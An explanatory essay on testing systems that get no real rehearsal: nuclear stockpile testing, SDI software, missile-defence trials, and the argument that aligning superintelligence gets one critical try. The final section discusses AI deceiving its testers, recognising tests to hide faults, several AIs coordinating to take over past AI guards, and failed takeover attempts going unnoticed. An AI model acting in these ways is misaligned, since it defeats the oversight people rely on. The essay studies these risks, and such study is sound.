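Officials later gave the order a broader meaning. In February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's senior arms control official, told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that "equal basis" referred to Russian and Chinese tests that had produced a nuclear yield. American officials accused China of conducting a secret test in June 2020 and muffling the seismic waves by decoupling, which typically means setting off the device in a large cavity. China called the accusation "entirely unfounded". Another State Department official, Christopher Yeaw, said on 17 February that the United States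 was ready to carry out low-yield tests, according to AFP's *US backs low-yield nuclear tests after China charges* (2026). Williams told Axios in March that the Chinese tests appeared to have yields in the hundreds of tons (*China's nuke tests "are not small," NNSA boss says*).

None of these officials questioned whether American warheads work. Navy Times' *Nominee to head US nuclear forces sees no need for warhead tests* (2026) reports that in March the officer nominated to lead US Strategic Command, which would carry out a nuclear attack, backed the latest certification. That same week DiNanno declined to rule out full-scale underground tests. On 13 May Wright told senators that the laboratory leaders and the head of Strategic Command had again certified the stockpile based on non-explosive tests. According to the Russian news agency TASS, Wright added that the president might want a nuclear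 test for "other reasons".

Schneider (2026), in *Why President Trump Ordered the Resumption of U.S. Nuclear Testing*, sets out the case for the order, drawing on the allegations against Russia and China. But matching a rival's low-yield tests would do little to settle the older dispute about reliability, because an explosion of a few hundred tons cannot show that a complete warhead would reach its full yield. Testing an old warhead at the highest yield allowed underground would be more informative, because it would provide the first explosive data on pits of that age and could show whether the codes were badly wrong, though it would still be only one test.

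The United States would also give up an advantage by resuming tests. Experts quoted in Losey's *Experts* (2025), a Defense News article, expected other countries to respond with their own tests and use them to catch up. China has acknowledged only 45 tests, so it could learn much more from each new one than the United States could. According to Exchange Monitor's *Morning Briefing* (2025), a simple American test would take only six to ten months to prepare, while a fully instrumented one would take two to three years. The simple test would suit a president who wanted to send a signal, but scientists would learn less from it.

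NNSA has shifted its emphasis towards production. Williams (2026) told a House committee in April that scientific stewardship would no longer be the agency's only defining role, and requested $27.4 billion for weapons activities. On 30 September, NNSA set off a chemical explosion in Nevada as an experiment in detecting other countries' tests. Singh (2026) reports in *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear blast* that the experiment focused on decoupled explosions, which Washington accuses China of carrying out.

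As of early December 2026, the United States was not known to have held a nuclear explosive test or set a date for one. In October, *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* (Atwood and Winkie, 2026) reported that the administration was seeking visits by each country to the other's nuclear sites. If the visits included China's test site at Lop Nur, inspectors might find evidence for or against the accusation behind the order. An explosion in Nevada could not provide that evidence.

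## Missile defence and software that only war could test

A missile defence has to work against an attacker who can study it and adapt the attack, whereas plutonium ages the same way whatever Russia or China does. In March 1983 President Reagan called on American scientists to make nuclear missiles "impotent and obsolete". Under the resulting Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), weapons in orbit and on the ground would shoot at Soviet missiles and warheads throughout their flight. Computers would have to detect the attack, work out each missile's path, tell warheads from decoys, assign weapons to targets and check for hits, with very little time for people to step in.

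In 1985 the programme's office in the Pentagon had a panel studying the software. David Parnas, a computer scientist who had spent more than eight years on software for military aircraft, resigned from the panel on 28 June because he believed nobody could test the software well enough to trust it. He did not object to weapons work in general.

### Parnas's argument

*Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (Parnas, 1985) starts from a difference between software and most other machinery. In a continuous system, a small change in conditions causes a small change in the result, so tests at a few points provide evidence about the points in between. The Navy's error model for Trident depends on this when it applies results from one route to another. A program has a vast number of separate states, and changing a single digit can send it down a different path.

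Programmers cannot test every state a program can be in either. *SDI* (1988), a report by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, cites a calculation for a pocket calculator that adds two eight-digit numbers. Trying every sum, at one a second, would take about 1.3 billion years.

Software nevertheless works well enough for daily use, which Parnas attributed to trial and error. Companies release a program when the rate at which they find new errors falls to a level managers accept. Users then find more errors, which programmers correct. The armed forces also corrected software already in use. Programmers flew by helicopter to Navy ships to make changes, and debugging notes covered the walls of trucks that had carried computers in Vietnam.

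SDI's software could not mature in this way. Even a minor change to an aircraft's software required ground tests and then flights that came close to battle conditions, and errors still turned up in combat. Nobody could stage a nuclear attack to test a missile defence. In a real attack, the warheads would arrive about half an hour after launch, which would leave no time to find an error, correct it and try again.

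The programmers would also have to guess what they were defending against. They needed to know how Soviet warheads and decoys behaved to decide how often to sample the sensors and how to filter out noise, but the Soviet Union could change some of that behaviour when it attacked. It could also destroy some of the defence's computers and jam the links between them. Because the amount of computing depended on the attack, programmers could not work out the worst case and check that the system would keep up.

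Parnas did not expect better methods to rescue the project. Since 1977 he had been helping the Navy to rewrite an existing program using the best academic techniques. The job was supposed to take two to four years, and it was still going on. He did not think mathematical proof would help either, because the programs he had seen proved correct were well under 500 lines long. Programmers have since verified much larger ones, but he also objected that a proof shows only that a program meets its specification, and nobody could write a trustworthy specification of a Soviet attack. He was equally sceptical of artificial intelligence, which at the time often meant copying the rules of thumb of human experts, because he doubted that any expert could reliably tell a warhead from a decoy in flight.

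He concluded that "we will never be able to believe, with any confidence, that we have succeeded". The software might have worked the first time, but nobody would have had good grounds for expecting it to.

### Testing a defence in parts

The rest of the panel, known as the Eastport Study Group, reported in December 1985. Its *Summer Study 1985* (1985) concedes much of Parnas's case, accepting that the software would contain errors and that only a war could test the whole system. It also criticises the contractors for designing the weapons and sensors first and treating the software as something to add later for less than 5% of the cost. The group thought the resulting designs would probably fail, because they needed excessively complicated software and could not be tested adequately.

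The Eastport Study Group proposed a looser design. Small clusters of satellites would track and shoot at whatever was in range, and pass only summaries up a chain of command. If each cluster could act independently, engineers could test one and infer how the rest would perform. The group compared this with testing offensive missiles. If 16 out of 20 test missiles hit their targets, planners can expect about 80% of the force to do so, because one missile's failure does not normally cause another's.

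However, satellites that do not coordinate will sometimes shoot at the same missile. The group estimated that this would require about 20% more shots, although the Office of Technology Assessment noted that the group had not released its analysis. A simple model suggests that the figure depends heavily on how much of the attack the defence tries to stop. If every shot destroys its target, perfectly coordinated satellites need f shots per attacking missile to destroy a fraction f of the missiles, while satellites that choose targets at random need about −ln(1 − f).

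| Share of 100 missiles destroyed | Shots with perfect coordination | Shots at random | Extra shots |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 30 | 36 | 19% |
| 60% | 60 | 92 | 53% |
| 90% | 90 | 230 | 156% |

Real satellites would do better than this, since they could detect which missiles were close and which had already gone. But the cost would still rise steeply for anything like the shield Reagan had described.

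A more serious weakness in the comparison with offensive missiles is that a broken part usually disables one missile, while identical copies of a program share every error and could all encounter the same unexpected conditions within minutes. To address this, the Eastport Study Group proposed having different companies write different versions. That would help with ordinary programming mistakes, but not if every company had relied on the same wrong description of Soviet decoys.

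A trial with a few targets could also miss errors that appear only in a large attack. The group warned that complex computer systems can run perfectly under a light load and fail under a heavy one. Safeguard, an earlier missile defence, had shot at one or two missiles at a time in its tests.

For the rest, the group relied on simulation. Engineers would run the real software through large numbers of imaginary battles, feed false sensor data to satellites already in orbit, and build several independent simulators to check against one another. The group thought that simulation of unprecedented thoroughness could "largely (but not completely)" replace traditional tests. But simulators need accurate data, and in 1989 a panel of the Army Science Board found that the United States could not predict how even its own targets would look to optical sensors in space, because virtually every experiment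 had given anomalous results.

Parnas also complained that nobody on the panel had built real battle-management software and that all its members stood to profit if the programme continued. Cohen and Seitz defended the Eastport report in *Star Wars Software*, replying that Parnas was pursuing his own "crusade" and had not responded to the report's contents.

### The assessment of 1988

The Office of Technology Assessment had both Parnas and Charles Seitz, who co-wrote the Eastport report, on its advisory panel. Another member, Victor Vyssotsky, had been responsible for developing Safeguard's software. The office reached a conclusion close to Parnas's. It found a "significant probability" that the defence would fail catastrophically in its first real battle, meaning that it would lose at least 90% of its performance. The office gave no figure for the probability and said that nobody had a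 reliable way to measure the dependability of such software.

Solomon Buchsbaum, a senior executive at Bell Laboratories, told Congress that the telephone network was the best precedent for SDI. The Office of Technology Assessment later compared the telephone network, SDI and Safeguard on the features that make people trust a large system.

| Feature | Telephone network | Safeguard | SDI |
|---|---|---|---|
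| Years of heavy use, including misuse | Yes | No | No |
| Surroundings that engineers can predict | Yes | No | No |
| Failures that do little harm | Yes | No | No |
| A task that rarely changes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Earlier systems of the same kind to learn from | Yes | Yes | No |

Engineers who maintained the telephone network's switching systems further undermined the comparison between that network and a missile defence. They wrote to Congress that new equipment rarely worked reliably at first, despite rigorous tests, and that new software had about one error in every thousand lines. They could take a failed exchange out of service and reroute its calls while they repaired it, but the operators of a missile defence would not be able to do the same during a battle.

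The space shuttle's software was another disputed precedent. The Eastport Study Group pointed out that it had never failed during ascent or descent. The Office of Technology Assessment described an early launch attempt in which a backup program, meant to protect against faults, could not synchronise with the four main computers. NASA had to postpone the launch but could try again the next day.

SDI officials answered that adequate tests would be possible, and that the United States had deployed Minuteman and Aegis, a naval air-defence system, without fully testing either. They were right about the two deployments, but Minuteman was an awkward example because the Air Force had learned of the Minuteman II's guidance failures from missiles already on alert. The Heritage Foundation's *Meeting the Challenge of SDI Battle Management* also rejected the assessment, and argued that a decentralised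 design would keep the software manageable.

Parnas had little to dispute in the assessment. It quotes a letter he had published in February 1987, in which he dismissed arguments about the number of errors because a program with few errors could still fail when it mattered. Systems, he wrote, "become trustworthy after real use, not before". Some other developers who advised the office were less categorical, and thought the software worth building in stages, with realistic tests at each, provided the government was prepared to abandon it. The government never deployed SDI, so neither view was tested.

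### Interceptors deployed before the tests were finished

The United States eventually deployed a much smaller defence, Ground-based Midcourse Defense, which is meant to stop a few missiles from a country such as North Korea. A rocket carries a "kill vehicle" into space, where the vehicle finds the warhead with an infrared sensor and destroys it by collision. President Bush ordered the deployment in December 2002, and the first interceptors went into silos in Alaska in 2004. The force has since grown to 44 interceptors, four of them in California.

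Spinardi (2008), in *Ballistic Missile Defence and the Politics of Testing*, traces the tests before and after that decision. Supporters argued that the military would learn from operating the system and use what it learned to improve it. The Army had made the same argument for Safeguard, but Congress voted to shut it down in October 1975, just after it became operational.

From 1999 to the end of 2023, the interceptors hit their targets in 12 tests out of 20.

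| Period | Tests | Hits |
|---|---|---|
| October 1999 to July 2000 | 3 | 1 |
| July 2001 to October 2002 | 4 | 4 |
| December 2002 to February 2005 | 3 | 0 |
| September 2006 to December 2008 | 3 | 3 |
| January 2010 to July 2013 | 3 | 0 |
| June 2014 to December 2023 | 4 | 4 |

Interceptors hit their targets in 12 of 20 tests, a success rate of 60%, with a lower bound of 43% at 90% confidence. Some counts give 21 tests because they include an attempt in May 2007 in which the target fell short and the interceptor was not launched. The lower bound assumes that the tests were independent, which is doubtful because hits and misses came in runs. A design fault could produce this pattern by making one interceptor after another fail until engineers corrected it. Chance alone would group the results this closely about one time in fifteen.

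Most of the early failures had mundane causes. In one test the kill vehicle's cooling system failed. In others the kill vehicle did not separate from its booster, or the interceptor never left its silo. In December 2002 vibration broke a pin in an electronic circuit. Engineers had packed foam around the part in earlier flights to reduce the shaking, and this had hidden the defect.

The defenders also typically knew in advance what the target was, what would fly beside it, and when and from where it would come. The target carried a radio beacon or a satellite-navigation transmitter, because no suitable radar could follow the first part of its flight. By early 2008 the programme had held no intercept tests at night, although sunlight changes how warm a warhead looks to an infrared sensor.

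General Ronald Kadish, who ran the programme until 2004, reasonably defended this approach by arguing that if engineers made an early test too complicated and it failed, they would struggle to find out why. He also said in 2001 that a programme with no failures was not trying hard enough. Supporters thought it fair to judge such tests as steps in development, while critics judged them as evidence of how the system would perform in a real attack. The critics had good reason to do so once the government put the interceptors on alert.

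Spinardi argues that deployment made the tests less useful. Once the interceptors were supposed to be ready for war, each flight became a public demonstration, and a failure embarrassed the whole programme. After three failures in a row, an independent review in 2005 recommended giving priority to successful tests, partly because they would impress adversaries. The agency billed its next intercept test, in September 2006, as a trial of sensors, but the kill vehicle also hit the target.

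As with the accuracy of ICBMs, people disputed how closely tests resembled war, but they did not divide simply into supporters and opponents of missile defence. Stanley Orman and Eugene Fox, who supported it, complained in 2007 that nobody knew how well the deployed system would perform. Spinardi (2009), in *Technological Controversy and US Ballistic Missile Defence*, describes a long-running dispute between supporters of ground-based and space-based weapons, and thinks it unlikely to end while neither side can point to experience of war. More flight tests could narrow the disagreement, but each costs about $100 million, and safety rules limit where missiles can fly.

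### The dispute over decoys

In space there is no air to slow a light object, so a balloon can travel alongside a warhead until both reach the atmosphere. The kill vehicle has to pick out the warhead before then.

In 1997 and 1998 two kill vehicles flew past a dummy warhead to observe it. Balloons of several sizes and decoys shaped like warheads accompanied it. The agency then used fewer and simpler decoys in later tests. Critics, including the physicist Theodore Postol, argued that it did so because the kill vehicle could not tell realistic decoys from the warhead. Philip Coyle, the Pentagon's director of operational testing, did not make that claim, but he told Congress in 2000 that the remaining large balloon looked very different from the warhead in infrared. The general in charge of the programme agreed that these were not demanding tests of discrimination, and said their main purpose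 was to show that one object could hit another.

The two sides largely agreed about how easy the decoys were, but disagreed about why and about how much a hit proved. The tests then became even easier, because no intercept attempt from December 2002 to early 2008 used decoys. Some later tests have included countermeasures again, but the public cannot judge how realistic they were.

The effect of good decoys could be enormous. Suppose an interceptor has a 60% chance of hitting a lone warhead. If the crew fires four and they fail independently, the chance that at least one hits is

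1 − 0.4⁴ ≈ 97%

Now add nine decoys that the kill vehicle cannot distinguish from the warhead. Each interceptor has one chance in ten of picking the right object, so its chance of hitting the warhead falls to 6%, and for all four the chance is

1 − 0.94⁴ ≈ 22%

Tests against a lone warhead would give the same 60% in both cases. But such decoys are difficult to build, and North Korea would probably have to test them in flight, where American sensors might observe them.

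### An opponent who adapts

Designers of offensive missiles also faced unknown conditions, but most of those conditions were fixed. Gravity along an Arctic route, for example, stays the same after the Navy learns to measure it. Bowyer (2002), in an article on teaching the SDI debate, notes that a missile defence, by contrast, must interpret sensor data that vary both with nature and with "the intentions of an intelligent adversary".

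Average test results can overstate how well a missile defence would perform against an informed opponent. Suppose a defence stops 90% of warheads in a simple daytime attack, 80% at night and 20% when they come with good decoys. Tests divided equally among the three would show an average of 63%. An attacker who knew the results would use decoys, and the defence would stop only 20%. Performance against an informed opponent therefore depends on the defence's worst case, which may be one that its designers have not thought to test.

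The attacker can also weaken the defence by choosing where to base its missiles. The Eastport Study Group calculated that a weapon in orbit with a range of 2,000 km covers about 2.5% of the Earth's surface. If the Soviet Union had launched all its missiles from one place, only about 2.5% of the orbiting weapons could have fired at them as they rose. Spreading the launchers over an area of 1,000 by 2,000 km would have raised the share to about 10%. A defence that did well against scattered launchers could therefore do badly if the attacker moved the launchers closer together.

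When an opponent changes tactics, earlier successes become much weaker evidence. Twenty-two straight hits would show at least 90% reliability against one kind of attack. At the past rate of 20 tests in about 24 years, that would take about 26 years, and a new decoy could make the engineers start again. The Office of Technology Assessment saw the same difficulty with software. How often programmers had to change the code would depend partly on Soviet countermeasures, every change would need new tests, and changes to an old program eventually introduce errors faster than anyone can remove them.

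An attacker has doubts too, since it cannot try its decoys against the real defence before a war. SDI officials argued that even a partial defence would make Soviet planners less sure of success, and the Bush administration later said much the same about its interceptors. The argument is reasonable for deterrence, but the attacker's doubts would not help the defence intercept warheads if an attack came anyway.

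### Golden Dome

In January 2025 President Trump ordered work on a much larger defence, now called Golden Dome, meant to counter Russian and Chinese missiles as well as North Korean ones. The plan revives SDI's idea of interceptors in orbit that would hit missiles soon after launch. In May 2025 the president put the cost at $175 billion and said the system would be working by the end of his term, in January 2029. According to press reports the following month, the Pentagon was planning the first major test for the last quarter of 2028.

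That schedule would leave less than four months between the first major test and the promised date, which is very little time to correct a serious fault and test again. A panel of the American Physical Society reported in 2025 that, even for the smaller task of stopping North Korean missiles, few of the main difficulties had been solved and many would probably remain unsolved after the fifteen years it had considered.

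The Pentagon could make its missile-defence tests more informative by letting an outside team choose the decoys and the moment of launch without telling the crew. This would show how well the defence works against a surprise, though only one that Americans had devised. Russia and China could watch the test and adjust their missiles before the next test.

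## The argument that AI gets one critical try

Designers of missile defences face an opponent who can study their tests and change the attack. Some writers on artificial intelligence think AI developers could face such an opponent in their own product. They worry about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at almost everything. Alignment means making an AI pursue the goals its developers intend. The first critical try is the first use of an AI so powerful that people could not recover if alignment failed.

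The best-known version of the argument comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), who published a long list of reasons for pessimism in June 2022. In the revised version, MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, he writes that "practically all of the real lethality" comes from having to succeed on the first critical try. He argues that developers can experiment safely only on AI that is too weak to kill everyone. Any method they find must then work the first time on AI that could, because if it fails, nobody will be left to find out why.

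### Why good behaviour might not carry over

Developers train an AI by scoring its behaviour and adjusting it to score better. They cannot train a superintelligence this way on the behaviour that matters most, because they would have to let it act dangerously and lower its score if it killed people. Instead, they have to train it under safe conditions and rely on its good behaviour carrying over to dangerous ones.

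Yudkowsky gives several reasons to doubt that tests on a weak AI will show how a stronger one would behave. A weak AI has no real chance of overpowering its operators, so no experiment on it can show directly what it would do if it had one. A stronger AI will have options that the weaker one lacked, and a problem that developers fixed earlier may come back. An AI might also behave well only to deceive its testers. Lacking better information, Yudkowsky guesses that about half of a superintelligence's alignment problems would first appear after this kind of deception does.

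Researchers could try to produce the later problems early, in a weak AI. According to MIRI's list, this could help, but only if the researchers foresaw all the problems, reproduced them in the right form and found remedies that still worked on a much stronger AI.

Yudkowsky argues that developers could not escape the problem by agreeing to build only weak AI, because someone else would eventually build a strong one. If five more groups could destroy the world two years after the first could, for example, developers would have a deadline as well as only one try.

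He expects that researchers with a hundred years and unlimited retries would solve the problem. He would also settle for a powerful AI with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, made the argument for general readers in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that the main difficulty is the gap between the time before an AI could kill everyone and the time after. They cite expensive space probes that failed even though skilled engineers had worked on them for years.

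### Two spacecraft and a line of forts

Yudkowsky's essay *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026) gives the fullest account of the examples. (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence.) He wrote it because he thought critics kept answering a claim he had not made. He uses each of the three main examples to address a common reply.

People sometimes reply that developers could correct an AI after releasing it, but a mistake can disable the means of correction, as happened with NASA's Viking 1 lander. NASA had built the lander to accept software updates by radio from Earth. In November 1982, after it had worked on Mars for six years, engineers sent an update to protect its ageing battery. The update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, so the lander could no longer receive a correction.

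Viking 1 is weaker evidence about conditions that nobody can test. Engineers might well have caught the error by trying the update on a copy of the lander on Earth, as a commenter on the essay suggested.

Mars Observer is a better example of the limits of testing. NASA lost contact with the probe in 1993, after 330 days in space and three days before it was due to enter orbit around Mars. The best guess is that fuel and oxidiser vapours leaked past a valve, collected in the feed lines and exploded when the engine restarted. Engineers could put a probe in a vacuum chamber and spin it to imitate the strain of launch, but they could not reproduce eleven months without gravity. They also had experience from earlier probes and an excellent grasp of the physics. Yudkowsky thinks the mission would have failed much sooner without this knowledge, but argues that it was not enough.

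Mars Observer's failure resembles that of the W47 warhead, whose safing device jammed after a time in storage. In both, a mechanical fault developed slowly under conditions that earlier tests had not reproduced. Engineers found the W47's fault by inspecting other warheads, but nobody could inspect Mars Observer.

The third example concerns the objection that people will see many small failures first. From 1929 France built the Maginot Line, a chain of forts along much of its border. It left the Ardennes forest more lightly defended because its generals expected a German army to need at least three days to get through, and probably a week. In May 1940 the Germans came through the Ardennes and France fell. The French fought many engagements and could lose some of them without losing the country, but they could not rebuild the line after losing the campaign.

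A commenter disputed this history, saying that France built the Maginot Line to push a German attack into Belgium, where the French army could meet it, and that the line did so but the army lost the battle. Yudkowsky answered that war games had shown the danger of an attack through the Ardennes and that the high command had dismissed it. The correction makes the line a poor example of a failed defence, though a plan can still fail when one part of it works as intended.

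Another commenter pointed out that Germany also had only one try, and its plan succeeded. So having one try does not by itself make failure likely. The chance of failure depends on how hard the task is and how much the real attempt differs from the rehearsals.

Yudkowsky thinks the difference between test conditions and real ones will be far greater for superintelligence than it was for Mars Observer. Developers understand how today's AI works inside much less well than NASA understood space. A capable AI could also tell a safe test from a real opportunity. He compares this with lending someone ten dollars to find out whether to trust them with a billion. The borrower might repay the ten dollars because so little isn't worth stealing.

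### What critics expect from experiments

Paul Christiano, who led alignment research at OpenAI and then founded the Alignment Research Center, answered Yudkowsky's original list within weeks. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano (2022) accepted that people would have to get alignment right on the first critical try. But he accused Yudkowsky of often conflating that claim with a different one, that nobody can learn anything about alignment from earlier experiments and failures.

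Christiano expected to learn a great deal from them. Researchers can already build small examples of alignment failures. They can also set standards for interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, and measure how far they fall short. They can study deception in the same way. If they solve it in time, they can also study the problems it might otherwise have hidden from them.

Christiano also doubted that developers would need to make a single large jump from weak AI to superintelligence. They train AI continuously as it becomes more capable, so each step could be fairly small. Training rewards impressive work, which makes it hard for an AI to hide its abilities for long. He expected AI to become good enough to speed up alignment research before it became catastrophically dangerous.

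Christiano also listed 19 points on which he agreed with Yudkowsky, some of them gloomy. People usually solve technical problems by trying things and fixing what fails. But companies can probably build valuable AI without solving alignment, so, as Christiano put it, "reality won't 'force us' to solve alignment until it's too late". He thought this made the problem much harder for institutions but not much harder for science. He also thought that no existing plan was especially likely to work without a lot of revision.

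Sam Marks, then a graduate student in mathematics, made a similar criticism in a comment on Christiano's post, writing that Yudkowsky's framing "downplays the importance of trial-and-error with non-critical tries". An AI might start trying to deceive people before it was good at deception, and researchers could learn from catching it.

This is a good reason to expect some warning. The value of that warning depends on what developers do after they catch an AI that is bad at deceiving them. If they change the training until their tests no longer detect deception, they may have removed the AI's motive to deceive or taught it to hide that motive better. Marks's argument holds only if researchers can tell which of these happened.

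### Carlsmith's four kinds of decisive advantage

In *On "first critical tries" in AI alignment* (2024), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith tries to separate the ideas that the phrase "first critical try" combines. He points out that critical tries are common. Anyone who sips from a new bottle of water is betting their life that it contains no deadly poison, and could not learn from being wrong. People don't worry about this because poison is so unlikely. Having only one try is alarming only if there is also reason to think failure is fairly likely.

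People sometimes succeed at a difficult technical task on the first try, as Carlsmith notes with the example of the moon landing. Engineers prepared for it in less dangerous settings that were similar enough to teach them what they needed. Two months before the landing, the crew of Apollo 10 rehearsed the mission in lunar orbit and took their lander down to about 15 km above the surface. Carlsmith thinks the real worry about AI is that no safe setting will be similar enough. That has to be argued for separately from the claim that there is only one try.

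Carlsmith places the critical try at the moment when AI gains a decisive strategic advantage, meaning roughly the ability to kill or disempower all humans if it tried. From then on, people's safety depends on AI choosing not to take over, and no longer on its inability to do so. He distinguishes four ways AI could reach this position.

| Kind of advantage | What AI could do | Carlsmith's view of avoiding it |
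|---|---|---|
| Unilateral | One AI could take over by itself | Possible, if the rest of the world stays strong enough compared with any single AI |
| Coordinated | Several AIs could take over by working together | Harder, but people could rely less on AIs to restrain one another, or stop them from coordinating |
| Correlated, short term | Several AIs could disempower people by seeking power at about the same time, without any agreement | Harder still, because cutting communication between AIs would not prevent it |
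| Correlated, long term | The same could happen over a longer period | Easier than over a short period, because people would have time to notice and correct each case |

Avoiding the first kind of advantage could create the second. If people can restrain a powerful AI only by having other powerful AIs watch it, defend computer networks against it and oppose it by force if necessary, then all these AIs might be able to take over together. Carlsmith mentions that people might avoid this by giving part of the guarding to AI that does not pursue goals of its own, or to ordinary tools whose properties they can check. They could also monitor the channels through which the AIs communicate, though he expects this to be difficult with superintelligent AI.

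AIs that never communicate could still act together. A war or a natural disaster might give many of them the same opportunity at once. One AI's attempt could also prompt others to join in before people reacted. Missile planners faced a similar difficulty, since adding missiles of one design offered no protection against a weakness they all shared. Adding more guard AIs might likewise do little good if they came from the same training as the AI they watched.

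Yudkowsky argues in the essay that if people set several superintelligences to police one another and the scheme fails, they still don't get another try. He also expects the AIs to strike a bargain among themselves that leaves people out. Carlsmith could accept the first point, since he describes coordination as its own kind of critical try. They differ more over the bargain, because Carlsmith thinks it is worth trying to keep the AIs from being able to make one.

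### Whether the critics misread the argument

In the 2026 essay, Yudkowsky accused people at AI companies and some safety researchers of working hard to misunderstand him. He said they could not answer his real argument, so they preferred to refute the idea that nobody can learn from earlier AI. In the comments, Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, quoted Christiano, Marks, Carlsmith and Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, as examples. He said they had all, to some degree, attacked a weaker position than Yudkowsky's.

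One commenter explained the complaint with an example about rent. Alice asks whether she and Bob will sell enough paintings to pay this month's rent. Bob replies that she is downplaying the importance of selling paintings. Alice knows that sales bring in money but wants to know whether they will bring in enough.

Others defended the critics. One commenter quoted the 2022 list's statement that "we can gather all sorts of information beforehand from less powerful systems", but noted that the list is extremely negative about what people could learn from this information about a dangerous AI. On this reading, Marks had summarised the list accurately, Christiano had mildly exaggerated it, and Carlsmith and Shlegeris had not claimed to be summarising it.

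That verdict seems fair. Christiano's "can't learn anything" is stronger than what Yudkowsky wrote, but a reader of the list could easily think he meant that. The 2026 essay at least makes clear that Yudkowsky doesn't hold the stronger view.

Marks replied that the clarification had not changed his mind, because he had never disputed that there would be critical tries. He thinks that every level of AI capability carries some probability of an irrecoverable catastrophe, and that work with weaker AI can substantially reduce that probability. How much this work helps depends on how long people have with the weaker AI, how well they use the time, and how similar the weaker AI is to the AI that follows. He says Yudkowsky points out ways such work could fail but seldom engages with the best reasons to expect it to succeed.

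Another commenter asked what "one-shot" adds to "extinction", since nobody can undo an extinction, whether an asteroid or an AI causes it. One answer was that a critical try is an attempt that is likely to prevent further attempts. If a mission to deflect a distant asteroid fails, people may have time to send another, so the main difficulty is the deadline. But a failed attempt to build a safe superintelligence could leave behind an AI that stops anyone from trying again.

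The same discussion covered the difficulties an AI would face in trying to take over. It would also be making its attempt for the first time, and people might shut it down if it failed. One commenter guessed that AI would get between ten and a thousand attempts. Another pointed out that people might never notice a failed attempt, such as the release of a pathogen that did not work as intended, so the AI could try something else. A third feared that companies would treat early, inept attempts as ordinary security problems, while later AIs learned from them.

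### An invented model of the disagreement

Christiano, Marks and Yudkowsky all accept that safe experiments teach something. A simple model shows how far apart they could still be. Suppose that a superintelligence could have ten fatal faults, each present with probability 0.5. If a fault is present, safe tests expose it and developers remove it with probability v. Any one fault then remains with probability 0.5(1 − v). If the faults are independent, the chance that none remains is

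P = (1 − 0.5(1 − v))¹⁰

With no tests, v is 0 and P is about one in a thousand. If tests catch nine faults in ten, v is 0.9 and P rises to about 60%. That is some 600 times higher but still leaves a 40% chance of disaster, so someone could truthfully call these tests either enormously valuable or far too weak. If v is 0.99, P is about 95%.

In the model so far, every fault could show up in a safe test. Yudkowsky expects some faults to appear only in highly capable AI. Safe tests would never catch those, so each possible fault of this kind halves the chance of success.

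| Possible faults that safe tests cannot reveal | Chance of success if tests catch 90% of the others | Chance of success if tests catch 99% of the others |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 95% |
| One | 32% | 48% |
| Two | 17% | 24% |
| Five | 2% | 3% |

The last row matches Yudkowsky's guess that about half the problems would first appear after AI had become deceptive. Even with perfect tests for the other five faults, the chance of success would be only 3%. Christiano's argument about deception is a case for moving to a higher row, with fewer hidden faults. If researchers solved deception while AI was still weak, they could see faults that would otherwise have stayed hidden. With one hidden fault and tests that catch 90% of the others, the chance of success is 32%. Exposing the hidden fault to the same tests would raise it to 60%, while improving the tests to 99% without exposing that fault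 would raise it only to 48%.

Nobody has measured v. Developers can count the faults their tests find, but not the faults those tests miss. They could plant known faults in a model and see how many the testers caught, much as the Navy's engineers fed simulated flights with known errors into their missile-tracking system. The result would be reliable only for the kinds of faults they thought to plant.

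Independence is also doubtful, because an AI that recognised the tests might conceal all its faults at once. Suppose there is a 20% chance of this, and that otherwise the tests catch 99% of faults. The chance of success is then about 76%. If the tests missed the same average share of faults, but missed each one independently, the chance would be only 33%. In this model, missing faults together is therefore less damaging than missing them independently. But more tests of the same kind could never raise the chance of success above 80%, because an AI that recognised the first tests would recognise the others too.

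### More than one critical try

Success with the first dangerous AI would not end the danger if developers then built a stronger one. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects several critical tries as each generation of AI helps to build the next. In a comment on Yudkowsky's essay, he put the chance of getting through a single try at about two in three, if the only problem were people's usual optimism about their own projects. Two independent tries at those odds would both succeed about 44% of the time.

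If the risk stayed at one in three, the chance of ten tries all succeeding would be less than 2%. Another commenter observed that even a falling risk may not be enough if it falls too slowly. If it fell from a third to a quarter, then a fifth and so on, the chance of surviving ten tries would be 17%, and it would approach zero as the number of tries grew. If the risk halved each time instead, the chance of surviving any number of tries would level off at about 47%.

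Kokotajlo expects the series to end, because some AI would eventually be capable enough to solve alignment for all its successors. Yudkowsky also thinks that a superintelligence beyond some level could easily align the next one. The danger is in the earlier generations, when it may be easier for an AI to make its successor smarter than to make it safe.

Kokotajlo put the chance of failure at 80 or 90% if companies carry on with their present plans to race one another. He suggested two ways to lower it. Developers could run large, realistic tests that the AI could not distinguish from real use, so that real use would be less of a first try. They could also add layers of monitoring and backup, so that one failure would not be fatal.

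He also puts much of his hope in interpretability, which might reveal a dangerous motive in time for people to stop. A sceptical reply was that the company would go ahead anyway for fear of its competitors. In war games that the AI Futures Project ran, AIs told company chiefs that they could not reliably align the next generation and asked for more time, but the chiefs overruled them. The games are weak evidence about what real executives would do, because the players were acting out an imagined future, but they show how a company could receive a warning and go ahead anyway.

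### Christiano's warning in November 2026

Christiano gave three public lectures in Toronto from 9 to 11 November 2026, at an annual series hosted by Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks. Wells (2026) reports in *Driverless* that Christiano began by saying there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". He put the risk at "something like a coin flip" if development continued as fast as possible. He hoped that governments would slow development, and thought this would lower the risk, though it would still be exceptionally high.

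A few days later, in Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), he gave figures for the coming year. He put the chance of a takeover closer to 10% than to 1%, and higher if developers took no precautions that significantly slowed them down. He also saw about a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year on the current course. According to Patel, he thinks no single existing approach has better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence. The hope is that AI will find a solution while it is rapidly improving itself.

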